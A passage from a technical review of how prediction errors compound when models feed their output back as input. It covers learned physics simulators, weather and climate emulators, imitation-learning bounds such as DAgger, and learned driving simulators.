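| Same model without its network | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
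| Direct network | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 42 | 4.5 |
| Direct, field recalculated from densities | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 | 0.26 |
| Direct, total charge corrected | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 67 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Direct, trained on four-step rollouts | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 | 2.8 |

The direct network's one-step error looks negligible, but its rollout error of 42 corresponds to a typical error of 6.5 in a system whose densities start close to 1. Correcting the total charge made the rollout worse because the correction added the same amount to every cell, which distorted the electric field.

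Across 64 configurations that Wang, Wei and Ling fixed in advance, the conservative model had the lower rollout error in 60 and the lower one-step error in only 19. This is strong evidence that one-step error was a poor guide to rollout error in this system. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of learned simulators, because the most accurate model in the table has no neural network. The simulator that generated the data also used almost the same equations and the same cell-by-cell method as the conservative model, so most of the answer was built into that model.

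Wang, Wei and Ling tried to remove this advantage by adding to the data a hidden flow that the model's equations lacked. The conservative model's rollout error was then 0.0404 with its network and 0.0406 without it, compared with 1.56 for the direct network. The built-in structure still helped a great deal, but the conservative model's network did not learn the missing physics.

Conservation does not guarantee accuracy either. When both networks had four layers, the direct one had a rollout error of 0.014 and the conservative one 0.040, although the direct network's total charge still drifted. With 64 cells instead of 16, the conservative method became unstable and produced densities as low as −19.7 before the safeguards acted. The test is one-dimensional, its walls neither absorb nor emit particles, and the densities start nearly uniform. Real plasmas in contact with a wall are much harder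 to simulate. Charge really is conserved, so enforcing its conservation is safer than enforcing a choice constraint in an economic model, which may be false.

### Predicting the change instead of the next state

A less restrictive kind of structure is to have the network predict a rate of change, and then add the change to the present state:

next state = present state + Δt × predicted rate of change

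Biswas (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, compared two networks of this type with three that predict the next state directly. All five had a similar number of parameters and trained on one-step predictions. The table gives their mean squared errors on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation:

| Network | What it predicts | Early in the rollout | Full rollout |
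|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Next state | 0.054 | 0.445 |
| LSTM | Next state | 0.061 | 0.552 |
| TCN | Next state | 0.072 | 0.903 |
| NeuralODE | Rate of change | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| CoRD | Rate of change | 0.054 | 0.194 |

The MLP, a plain feed-forward network, was as accurate as the best two networks early on but had about twice their error over the full rollout. The networks that predict a rate of change also had the lowest errors on a double pendulum and a two-dimensional fluid. When Biswas removed CoRD's features one at a time, making it predict the next state directly reduced accuracy the most.

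To explain the differences, Biswas measured the new error each network adds in one step and how fast a small disturbance grows over several steps of a rollout. The rate-of-change networks did best on both. When LSTM, a network with an internal memory, started from true states, one step shrank small errors, which suggests a stable model. But in a rollout, disturbances grew faster in LSTM than in almost any other network. Biswas attributes this to distribution shift: LSTM makes large one-step errors, so its rollout soon reaches states where it amplifies errors.

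The comparison has limits. For the two fluid-like systems, the networks worked on a compressed version of the field, and none had conservation laws built in. All the networks also received the starting state as an extra input at every step, which a simulator would not normally need.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, explain why predicting a rate of change helps. Their analysis replaces the amplification factor L with a matrix J, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a network that predicts the next state, nothing prevents J from amplifying errors, and in their tests it usually amplified them. For a network that predicts a rate of change, J is the identity matrix plus a term proportional to the small time step, so old errors carry over almost unchanged,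 as when L = 1 in the error bound. Ainslie and colleagues checked this on 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

The added term must also be small, which the formula alone does not ensure. Advancing the exact equation with the simplest version of this method and the same time step would multiply errors in the finest waves about a thousandfold per step. The trained networks avoid this because the rates of change they learn are smooth and barely respond to fine waves. Ainslie and colleagues attribute both the stability and the spectral bias to this smoothness, so a network that learned the fine waves correctly could lose some of its stability.

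## Weather and climate models

Weather forecasters and climate scientists both simulate the chaotic atmosphere, often with similar neural networks. But a weather forecast covers about two weeks, and the next one starts from new observations, while a climate simulation may run for centuries without new observations. A network that does well at one task can fail at the other.

### Forecasts in six-hour steps

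A learned weather model starts from an *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. A weather centre makes the analysis by using new measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations to correct a short forecast from a physical model. The learned model learns from decades of past analyses to predict the state a few hours later, and makes longer forecasts by repeating that step.

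WeatherNext 3, which Google released in September 2026, forecasts 15 days in 60 six-hour steps. Each step takes the two preceding six-hour windows and predicts the next one, including hourly values for rain and surface temperature (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). The model therefore produces an hourly forecast by feeding its output back 59 times, instead of the 359 times that one-hour steps would require. It never feeds some variables back as inputs, so errors in them cannot spread to later steps.

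Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023, were the first learned models to rival the best physical forecasts. According to Google, GraphCast beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in more than 90% of test cases. ECMWF stopped running both models in May 2026 and now uses its own learned model, AIFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has 5 to 15% lower errors than the physical model for forecasts of up to 15 days. WeatherNext 3 is probably the most accurate global model of 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites live evaluations by an independent company, Brightband.

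### Restarting from observations

Monday's weather forecast may be far off by the following week, but Tuesday's starts from a new analysis instead of continuing Monday's, which makes it a rolling-origin forecast. A little of the old error survives because each analysis begins with a short forecast from the physical model, but new measurements keep correcting it. A weather model only has to stay accurate for 15 days, even if it would behave badly on day 50.

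Weather centres produce a global analysis every six hours. Each takes hours to prepare, so the latest one is always 6 to 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 restarts every hour by adding satellite images about an hour old. At 14:00, for example, it combines the physical model's estimate for 08:00 with images from 08:00 to 13:00. Rasp and colleagues found that this improved short forecasts, especially of rain.

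A restart removes the model's own errors, but the starting states can also change. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physical model that produces its analyses. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) compared two months of forecasts started from the old and new analyses. The physical model's forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing version of AIFS got worse. Those three had all had a final round of training on ECMWF's earlier analyses, which made them more accurate but also more sensitive to the exact starting state. ECMWF retrained AIFS with data from the new system. The change in analyses is a distribution shift from outside the model, like the clutch signals that Schoukens and Ljung describe.

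### Training on several steps

One-step training never shows a network the effects of its own errors. In *multi-step training*, the network runs forward on its own output for K steps, and the training penalizes the error at each of them:

loss = [E(1) + E(2) + … + E(K)] / K

Here E(k) is the error after k steps. Because the later terms include old errors that the network has amplified, multi-step training can produce a network with a slightly larger one-step error but a smaller amplification factor, L. Suppose one network has a one-step error of 1 and L = 1.1, and another has a one-step error of 1.1 and L = 1. One-step training would favor the first network, but after 12 steps the error bound is 21.4 for the first and 13.2 for the second.

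GraphCast's developers trained it first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to 12 steps (three days). They found that training on fewer steps gave better short forecasts and worse long ones. Training on long rollouts needs much more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step to work out how each parameter affected the final error. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, call the memory requirement prohibitive for large models and note that some developers calculate parameter adjustments from the last step only.

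A less obvious drawback of training on squared error over several days is that it blurs forecasts. Suppose a storm will reach one of two towns in five days, with equal probability, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to that town while the other has 10. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns otherwise, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100. This training therefore favours forecasting a weak storm in both towns, which cannot happen. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, found that GraphCast's forecasts lost more fine detail the further ahead they went.

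Many newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different possible forecasts, and train on a score that rewards realistic variety:

score = average |member − truth| − ½ × average |member − another member|

Lower scores are better. If half of the ensemble members have the storm in one town and half have it in the other, the score in either town is 10 − 5 = 5. The blurred forecast scores 10, and so does a single forecast with the storm in only one town. WeatherNext 3 is trained on a score of this kind and produces 64 members.

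### Fewer, larger steps

Longer steps also reduce the number of times a model uses its own output as input. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and uses the longest steps that fit, so a seven-day forecast takes seven steps instead of the 28 it would take with 6-hour steps. *WeatherMesh-3* describes a model that also has several step lengths. The model keeps the forecast in a compressed internal format between steps, which avoids converting it to a weather map and back each time.

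A weather model with longer steps adds fewer errors, but the atmosphere's chaos amplifies each error just as fast. If small errors double every two days, an initial error grows 32-fold in ten days whatever the step length. Over that time, a six-hour model adds 40 new errors and a daily model adds ten. The error bound after ten days is 342 times the one-step error for the six-hour model (L = 1.09 per six hours) and 75 times for the daily model (L = 1.41 per day). The daily model therefore has the lower bound if its one-step error is less than 4.6 times the six-hour model's.

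Models with very long steps are short of training data, as are direct forecasts. A model with a one-month step has only 360 separate months to learn from in 30 years of data. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addresses this by training long-step models on about 15,000 years of weather simulated by another network, DLESyM. These models need few iterations, but they can also learn any errors in DLESyM's climate.

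### Two years without a restart

Lehmann and colleagues ran eight learned models from a single starting date for two years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. They recorded when each model's extreme values began to grow exponentially, when it stopped reproducing the seasons, and when it had too much energy in its shortest waves. The table gives the number of days until each failure appeared in the temperature near the ground. A dash means the failure didn't appear within 730 days.

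| Model | Values blow up | Seasons lost | Too much fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| SFNO | – | – | – |
| DLESyM | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 126 | – |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |

Other variables failed at different times. In AIFS, a standard measure of air pressure about 5 kilometres up blew up after 21 days, only six days after AIFS stops outperforming ECMWF's physical model. Aurora forecasts the weather well and also ran for two years without blowing up, so a model can be both accurate and stable.

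These failures were hard to predict from one-step scores. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO with and without certain shortcuts that carry information past some of the network's layers. Removing the shortcuts raised one-step error by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, but the altered Aurora stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle in ground temperature after 8 days and the altered SFNO after 78.

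The stable models shrink errors that do not look like weather. When started from a state with strong random noise added, Aurora and SFNO removed most of the noise within days and then produced realistic weather, while GraphCast amplified it. Aurora also produced realistic weather when started from a picture of a cat. In terms of the error bound, a stable model amplifies differences between two plausible states of the atmosphere, as it must because the atmosphere is chaotic, but shrinks departures from plausible states.

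The date also helps keep a rollout from drifting. Most of these models receive it as an input, and unlike the simulated weather, it is always correct. When the researchers started Aurora and AIFS with January weather but gave them a date in June, both moved to June conditions within days. Pangu-Weather has no date input and settled into a state without seasons.

Predicting the whole next state, instead of the change from the current one, also made long rollouts more stable. Biswas and Ainslie and colleagues found the opposite for simpler systems. Predicting the whole state may help because the model can leave out errors in its input instead of carrying them over.

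### A thousand years with DLESyM

The Deep Learning Earth System Model, or DLESyM, comes from the University of Washington. Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*, built it from two small networks on a grid with cells about 110 kilometres wide. One network predicts nine variables of the atmosphere and the other predicts only the temperature of the sea surface. They take turns in cycles of four days:

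1. The atmosphere network takes eight steps of 12 hours with the sea temperature held fixed.
2. The program averages the simulated wind, air pressure and outgoing heat over the first and second pairs of days.
3. The ocean network uses these averages to predict the sea temperature two and four days after the start of the cycle.
4. The next cycle begins with the new sea temperature.

The researchers trained the two networks separately, using observed data in place of the other's output. The training penalized the atmosphere network's errors over only 24 hours and the ocean network's over eight days, and it did not reward a realistic climate. They chose 24 hours because it covers a full day-night cycle without pushing the network towards a blurred average of several days.

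The model then simulated 1,000 years, or 730,000 steps of the atmosphere network, in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. A standard climate model of similar resolution would need about 90 days on 1,280 processors. Global average temperatures showed almost no trend, and the seasons stayed regular. In January 3016, the model produced a sharply defined winter storm off Newfoundland.

Cresswell-Clay and colleagues compared a 100-year run of DLESyM with four leading climate models. DLESyM ranked first on the seasonal cycle of the Indian monsoon and on *blocking*, in which stationary areas of high pressure divert storms for days. On the main patterns of pressure variation, it ranked second in the southern hemisphere and third in the northern. It also matched the observed number and strength of tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific better than the other four, although its cyclone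 season peaked a month early.

DLESyM had an advantage in most of these comparisons because it learned from historical data for 1983 to 2016, and the researchers tested it largely against the same dataset and period. The standard models calculate weather from physical equations, and their developers did not fit them to that record in the same way.

DLESyM's El Niño events, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, were too weak. One likely reason is that the ocean network represents only the surface, while real El Niños also depend on heat stored below it. According to a 2025 summary in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, DLESyM represents Atlantic hurricanes poorly, as the standard models do, and other learned models forecast more accurately up to about 15 days ahead. AIFS forecasts better than DLESyM for two weeks but, unlike DLESyM, cannot run for a year.

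DLESyM has no input for greenhouse gases, so a correct simulation should have a steady climate. The lack of a trend is therefore evidence that the model did not drift, but only indirect evidence, because there are no observations for the year 3016. A simulated climate can also be steady and still be wrong in other ways, such as DLESyM's weak El Niños.

The 1,000-year run may also have been lucky. In *Long-Range Distillation*, DLESyM was run for 90 years from each of 200 start dates, and about 14% of the runs became unstable. If runs fail at a constant rate, about 19% would last 1,000 years. Cresswell-Clay and colleagues also reported 12 stable 100-year runs, and the chance of all 12 staying stable at that failure rate is about 13%. The two studies may have set up the model differently, but one long run is weak evidence of how often others would succeed.

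### Keeping the physical equations

A *hybrid* model solves the known equations for large-scale air movement and uses a network only for processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. For most older hybrids, developers trained the network separately to predict the effect of these processes from recorded states. They then inserted it into the solver, where it received states that the combined model had produced, and many of these hybrids became unstable or drifted.

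Kochkov and colleagues avoided this in NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, by writing a solver that lets training work backwards through the equations, so the network learns while running inside the simulation. They lengthened the training rollouts gradually from six hours to several days, because the model was too inaccurate for longer ones early in training. To limit blurring, the squared error used to train the single-forecast version leaves out more fine detail as the forecast gets longer, and a separate penalty keeps the energy at each scale realistic.

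NeuralGCM and GraphCast were the most accurate of the models compared for forecasts one to three days ahead. NeuralGCM's forecasts were sharper than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but blurrier than those of ECMWF's physical model. NeuralGCM also kept a more realistic balance between wind and pressure than GraphCast.

In long runs, the physical equations have not made NeuralGCM more stable than DLESyM:

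| Model | Sea temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DLESyM, original study | Simulated | One run of 1,000 years and 12 of 100 years stayed stable |
| DLESyM, *Long-Range Distillation* | Simulated | About 86% of 200 runs lasted 90 years |
| NeuralGCM, 1.4° grid | From observations | 35 of 37 runs lasted 2 years |
| NeuralGCM, 2.8° grid | From observations | 22 of 37 runs lasted 40 years |
| NeuralGCM, 1.4° grid with random variation | From observations | Broke down after about 4 months |

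Assuming constant failure rates, the 40-year NeuralGCM runs failed about eight times as often per year as the 90-year DLESyM runs. DLESyM also had the harder task, because only NeuralGCM received observed sea temperatures. This is like giving the lake forecast recorded rainfall. The 22 NeuralGCM runs that did not fail reproduced the warming since 1980, but their input included the warming of the sea.

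*Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) describes runs that broke down after four months. Winds high in the atmosphere began to converge or spread apart rapidly, and the learned part of the model amplified this motion. Halving a few of the network's weights suppressed the breakdown, but the edited model still had regional biases. Using correct equations for part of a model therefore doesn't limit the amplification factor of the whole model.

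In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes hybrid models as mostly still experimental, partly because their learned components sometimes become unstable. But NeuralGCM has improved, and newer versions took part in a comparison for which each team submitted five 46-year simulations.

### Whether a stable climate model can simulate a warmer one

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models, including DLESyM and two versions of NeuralGCM. The protocol called for training on data from 1979 to 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2024, with observed sea temperatures as an input throughout. Most models reproduced the average climate better than a conventional physical model did. But three (ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5) underestimated the warming of the last ten years, even though their inputs included the warmer sea temperatures.

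The researchers then repeated the runs with the sea 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere. Physical models predict that land will warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM roughly agreed with the physical model used for comparison. Two others warmed, but not more over land than over the sea. The three models that had underestimated recent warming also warmed too little over the sea, and they cooled over land, which is physically implausible.

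Such errors do not require feedback. cBottle generates each moment's weather from sea temperatures, without using its previous output, yet it still cooled the land when the sea was 4 degrees warmer. A sea that warm lies outside its training data, so the error comes from distribution shift alone. In a rollout, the property that makes a model stable could make this worse, because a network that shrinks departures from familiar weather may also remove real warming.

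DLESyM may have done well without learning why land warms faster. The model needs a sea temperature in every cell, so its developers fill in the land cells by interpolating between coasts, and the experiment raised those values by 2 or 4 degrees too. cBottle and MD-1.5 received unchanged values over land. Henn and colleagues note that such differences cannot explain all the results. ACE2.1 also cooled the land, although it combines land and sea temperatures in much the same way as NeuralGCM.

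NeuralGCM did worse in an earlier test. Kochkov and colleagues found that it produced some of the expected responses when the sea was 1 or 2 degrees warmer, but at 4 degrees its response was wrong, and the warmer simulations drifted. The model's physical equations still hold in a warmer atmosphere, but the network that represents clouds was trained only on data from the present climate.

Adding carbon dioxide as an input is not a simple remedy. Its concentration has risen steadily, so a network can use it to identify the year and learn when each El Niño happened. The comparison therefore excluded it. A similar version of ACE2 that received carbon dioxide had reproduced past warming, but carbon dioxide and temperature rose together in the training data, so this doesn't show that the model learned how carbon dioxide causes warming.

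According to Schmidt, networks learn the wrong response from historical data because they learn to rely on persistence, since conditions usually change little from one step to the next. If the sea suddenly warms, such a network leaves the air as it was, while a physical model warms the air. Some researchers have proposed training on simulations in which sea temperatures change abruptly and almost at random, so that persistence no longer predicts the next step well. Physical models would have to generate those simulations and also serve as the reference, because no observations exist of a world with seas 4 degrees warmer.

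## Robots and driving simulators

A program that steers a car changes what its cameras record next, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows the kerb up close, and the program has to choose a steering angle for a view that careful drivers rarely see.

In robotics, a *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions. The simplest way to build one is *imitation learning*, in which a model is fitted to recordings of an expert doing the task so that it predicts the expert's action from each observation. Testing the model on other recordings of the expert is a one-step test, and letting the policy act on its own is a rollout.

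### Why one mistake can spoil the rest of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of a policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the expert's own runs, the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability p(t) at step t, and these probabilities average e.

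Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most p(t). After it, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training is no guide. In the worst case every step from then on costs 1, and there are at most T of them. Adding up over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ T × [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T)] = T × Te = T²e

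For an error rate of e = 0.01 per step and a run of T = 100 steps, the bound is 100 failed steps, which is every step in the run. It is loose here because a mistake at step 90 can spoil only the last 11 steps. A policy that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers fails on 37 of the 100 steps on average. In the one-step test, the same policy averages one mistake per 100 steps.

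No general argument can improve on the square, because some tasks do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of e when it receives the correct previous item, the program makes

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2

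mistakes on average when it runs on its own output. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, that is about 29. The formula describes a sequence of two symbols in which each error flips everything that follows, until another error flips it back.

### Corrections on the policy's own states

Collecting more expert data of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the program learned only from a human's laps, it kept falling off no matter how many laps it was given, because the laps were nearly identical and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a program that learned only from an expert's play often got stuck right in front of obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

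Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the policy goes:

1. Record the expert and fit a first policy.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The improvement was smaller when Ross and colleagues applied the method to reading handwritten words, where the program uses each predicted letter to help predict the next. The share of letters read correctly rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program's input also includes an image of the current letter, so a mistake on the previous letter changes only a small part of that input.

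The cost now grows in proportion to T, which can be shown by letting the policy act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. The expert takes every action when t = 0, and the policy takes every action when t = T. Raising t by one replaces a single expert action with one of the policy's. The cost changes only if the two actions differ, and then it rises by at most u, the largest increase that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps the extra cost is therefore at most uTe, where e is now the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches.

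The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout and assumes that a mistake costs at most five steps if an expert can repair it:

| Steps T | Mistakes in a one-step test (Te) | Bound with recovery (5Te) | Policy that never recovers | General bound (T²e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 37.2 | 100 |

DAgger's gain depends on u. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so a fall does little harm. If a fall ended the race, u could be as large as T, and the bound would be quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert who can choose the right action in thousands of unfamiliar states, and its bad early policies have to act, which is harmless in a game but not on a road.

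### Slower and faster growth

The quadratic bound also implies that, if e is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the total error the same. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ten times as many can be enough, without any corrections from the expert.

One argument counts the runs that contain a mistake instead of the mistaken steps. An error rate of 1% per step can mean that mistakes are spread evenly, in which case 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. It can also mean that the policy gets one run in a hundred completely wrong and the rest completely right, in which case the average extra cost is at most 1 step per run. In general, if a run has T steps and contains a mistake with probability p, the average extra cost is at most Tp. The policy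 and the expert follow the same path until the first mistake, so p is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the policy's.

Foster and colleagues showed that a common training method keeps p small however long the runs are. The method penalizes the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a policy that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses one set of parameters for all steps. Longer demonstrations then supply more evidence about the same parameters. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, quadratic growth can return, and DAgger can help again. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T².

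Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. For a given number of demonstrations, the policy did not lose a larger share of the expert's score on longer tasks.

The quadratic bound is useless when a policy has to match a number exactly. No program chooses precisely the expert's steering angle, so by the strict definition it errs at every step and e is 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, a policy's error when it controls the system can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves.

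A simple example shows how this can happen. A cart rolls along a groove that halves any sideways deviation at each step, and the policy pushes the cart sideways by k times the deviation it sees:

next deviation = (0.5 + k) × deviation

If an expert always keeps the cart exactly in the middle, the deviation in the data is always zero, so the data contain no information about k. If the fitted policy has k = 0.6, the amplification factor is 1.1, and a deviation of 1 centimetre grows to 1.2 metres in 50 steps. The combined system is unstable even though the groove is stable on its own and the policy makes no error on the expert's data.

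A policy can sometimes avoid amplifying its errors by not reacting at all. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of systems in which this doesn't work. Each system has its own expert, whose actions would destabilize the other system, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the policy is in. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will therefore amplify errors in at least one of the two.

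The proof does not cover every kind of policy, which leaves some ways to avoid the problem. One is to choose several actions at a time and carry them out without using new observations, called action chunking in robotics. The policy can't react to its own errors during each batch, so a stable system has time to shrink them. In the paper's simulations, policies that issued four or eight actions at a time drifted less than those that issued one. Policies that chose actions at random, in a way that depended on the state, also did better than a plain network trained on squared error.

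Varied demonstrations can also solve the problem. In the groove example, an expert who sometimes starts off-centre reveals the right k. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system itself is unstable, as when balancing a pole, no method that learns only from an expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

### Learned models of a robot's own movements

Instead of copying an expert, a robot can learn a model of how its body responds to each action, try out sequences of actions in that model, and choose the best. Most of these planners look 20 to 30 steps ahead. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans again, so each forecast starts from the latest observation (a rolling-origin forecast).

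*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) examines why such models fail over long horizons. Its main test system has three variables and a setting, ρ, that determines how much of a deviation remains after each step, as 0.95 does in the lake example. The system itself had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the long-run error. When ρ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. It became much larger as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

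Other factors mattered less. More noise raised the overall error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 made little difference as long as the system stayed equally stable. The type of network mattered on some robots, but the ranking varied between robots. Predicting the change in the state, which helped Biswas's networks and hurt some of the weather models, was better on only some robots.

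Some of this error comes from randomness rather than drift, because Lambert and colleagues redrew the effect of the actions at random for every run, so no model could have learned it. Even a perfect model has a larger error when ρ is close to 1, because unpredictable changes persist for longer. When the researchers removed the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold but followed the same pattern. A model that always predicted zero was about as accurate as the neural network on this system, though it would be useless for choosing an action.

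Another experiment used recordings from a 27-gram flying robot, most of which end in a loss of control or a collision. The model trained on less frequent readings was clearly more accurate after the same number of steps, even though its steps covered more time. This is consistent with the argument for longer steps in weather models.

### Testing drivers on recorded roads

Developers of self-driving cars often use *open-loop* tests, which compare a program's choices with those of a human driver on recorded drives. In a *closed-loop* test, the program drives on a road or in a simulator, and its choices affect the situations it faces next.

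Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in a simulated town and saved versions at several stages of training. They then compared each version's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in a town it had not seen. Among the half of the versions with the lowest steering error, the correlation between the two was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a few large mistakes in turns, which hardly affected its average.

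The correlation between steering error and success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the researchers added recordings from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees when it has gone off course, so the test also covers states that a good driver avoids. Each success rate is noisy because it comes from only 25 trips, but noise can't be the main reason for the low initial correlation, since the higher one relies on the same trips. Adding up the steering errors over several consecutive moments did not help, although a steady error in one direction is more dangerous than one that alternates. Counting only the larger errors raised the correlation to about 0.65 without extra cameras.

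Measures like these have worked less well on harder roads. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 versions of a newer driving model on 36 routes in the same simulator, using a score that also penalizes collisions and traffic violations. The two best measures from 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was unsure produced a correlation of 0.69. To estimate how unsure the model was, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

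This is an improvement, but the measure combines several kinds of error using optimized weights, so its correlation could be lower on new models. In trials with a remote-controlled car among pedestrians, it best predicted trip completion, but plain average error better predicted the overall score.

### Simulated roads that drift

Closed-loop tests on real roads are dangerous, so developers need simulators, and a learned simulator predicts each step from its own earlier predictions. Most learned simulators produce camera images, which the driving program processes as if they were real. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the driving program's internal summary of the scene, which takes about 0.05 seconds per step.

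Wu and colleagues compared two ways of simulating a moment several seconds ahead. The iterated version repeats half-second steps, while the direct version jumps to the chosen moment from a real recorded scene, much like direct forecasts in economics. The researchers passed each simulated scene to the driving program UniAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The error in this table is the distance between the end of that path and the end of the path that UniAD plans from the real scene:

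| Seconds simulated | Iterated | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 m | 0.97 m |
| 1.5 | 1.32 m | 1.14 m |
| 2.5 | 1.42 m | 1.13 m |
| 4.0 | 1.45 m | 1.23 m |

The iterated version was slightly better at half a second, when neither version had yet used its own output. The direct version had to learn jumps of many lengths, which probably made it somewhat less accurate on the shortest. With TransFuser, a second driving program, the iterated version's average error along the planned path rose from 0.38 to 0.58 metres over four steps, while the direct version's rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. The iterated version had the lower error for the first two steps.

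Missing information about which vehicle in one scene corresponded to which in the next caused more error than feedback did. An iterated version without this information had an error of 3.76 metres at four seconds, compared with 1.45 metres with it. Predicting directly instead of iterating reduced the error by only another 0.22 metres.

All these tests gave FlowSim the recorded positions of the other vehicles and the car's recorded motion at the target moment. As with the recorded rainfall in the lake forecast, these inputs make the errors smaller than they would be in a real closed-loop test. The direct version also needs a recorded scene close to the simulated one, which is harder to find the further the simulated car strays from the recording. Wu and colleagues ran a 5.5-second closed-loop simulation in which they made a stopping vehicle keep going. The result looked plausible, but there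 is no recording to check it against.

When there is no real scene to restart from, developers can train the simulator to recover from its own errors. *HorizonDrive* (2026) describes a model that generates video in short chunks, using its own earlier frames as input. In the first stage of training, the model runs on its own output until the frames deteriorate, then learns to produce the next frames of the real recording from the damaged ones. This resembles DAgger, with the recording in place of the expert. But the recording contains only what followed the real scene, so the model learns to return to the recorded drive rather than continue correctly from wherever it has drifted.

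The second stage uses the resulting model to train a faster one, which also trains on its own rollouts. The next table compares training rollouts of different lengths. The video measure is the statistical distance between generated and real videos, and the rotation error is how far the car's simulated direction is from its real direction. Lower is better for both.

| Chunks per training rollout | Video distance | Rotation error |
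|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 3.4° |
| 4 | 139 | 3.0° |
| 20 | 93 | 2.6° |

Four chunks were enough to improve the car's simulated motion, but the video improved only with 20 chunks. Three other methods for limiting drift, retrained on the same base model and data, had video distances between 148 and 161. The teacher's stability mattered more than the student's starting point. Recovery training cut the distance from 142 to 108 when only the teacher received it, and to 129 when only the student did.

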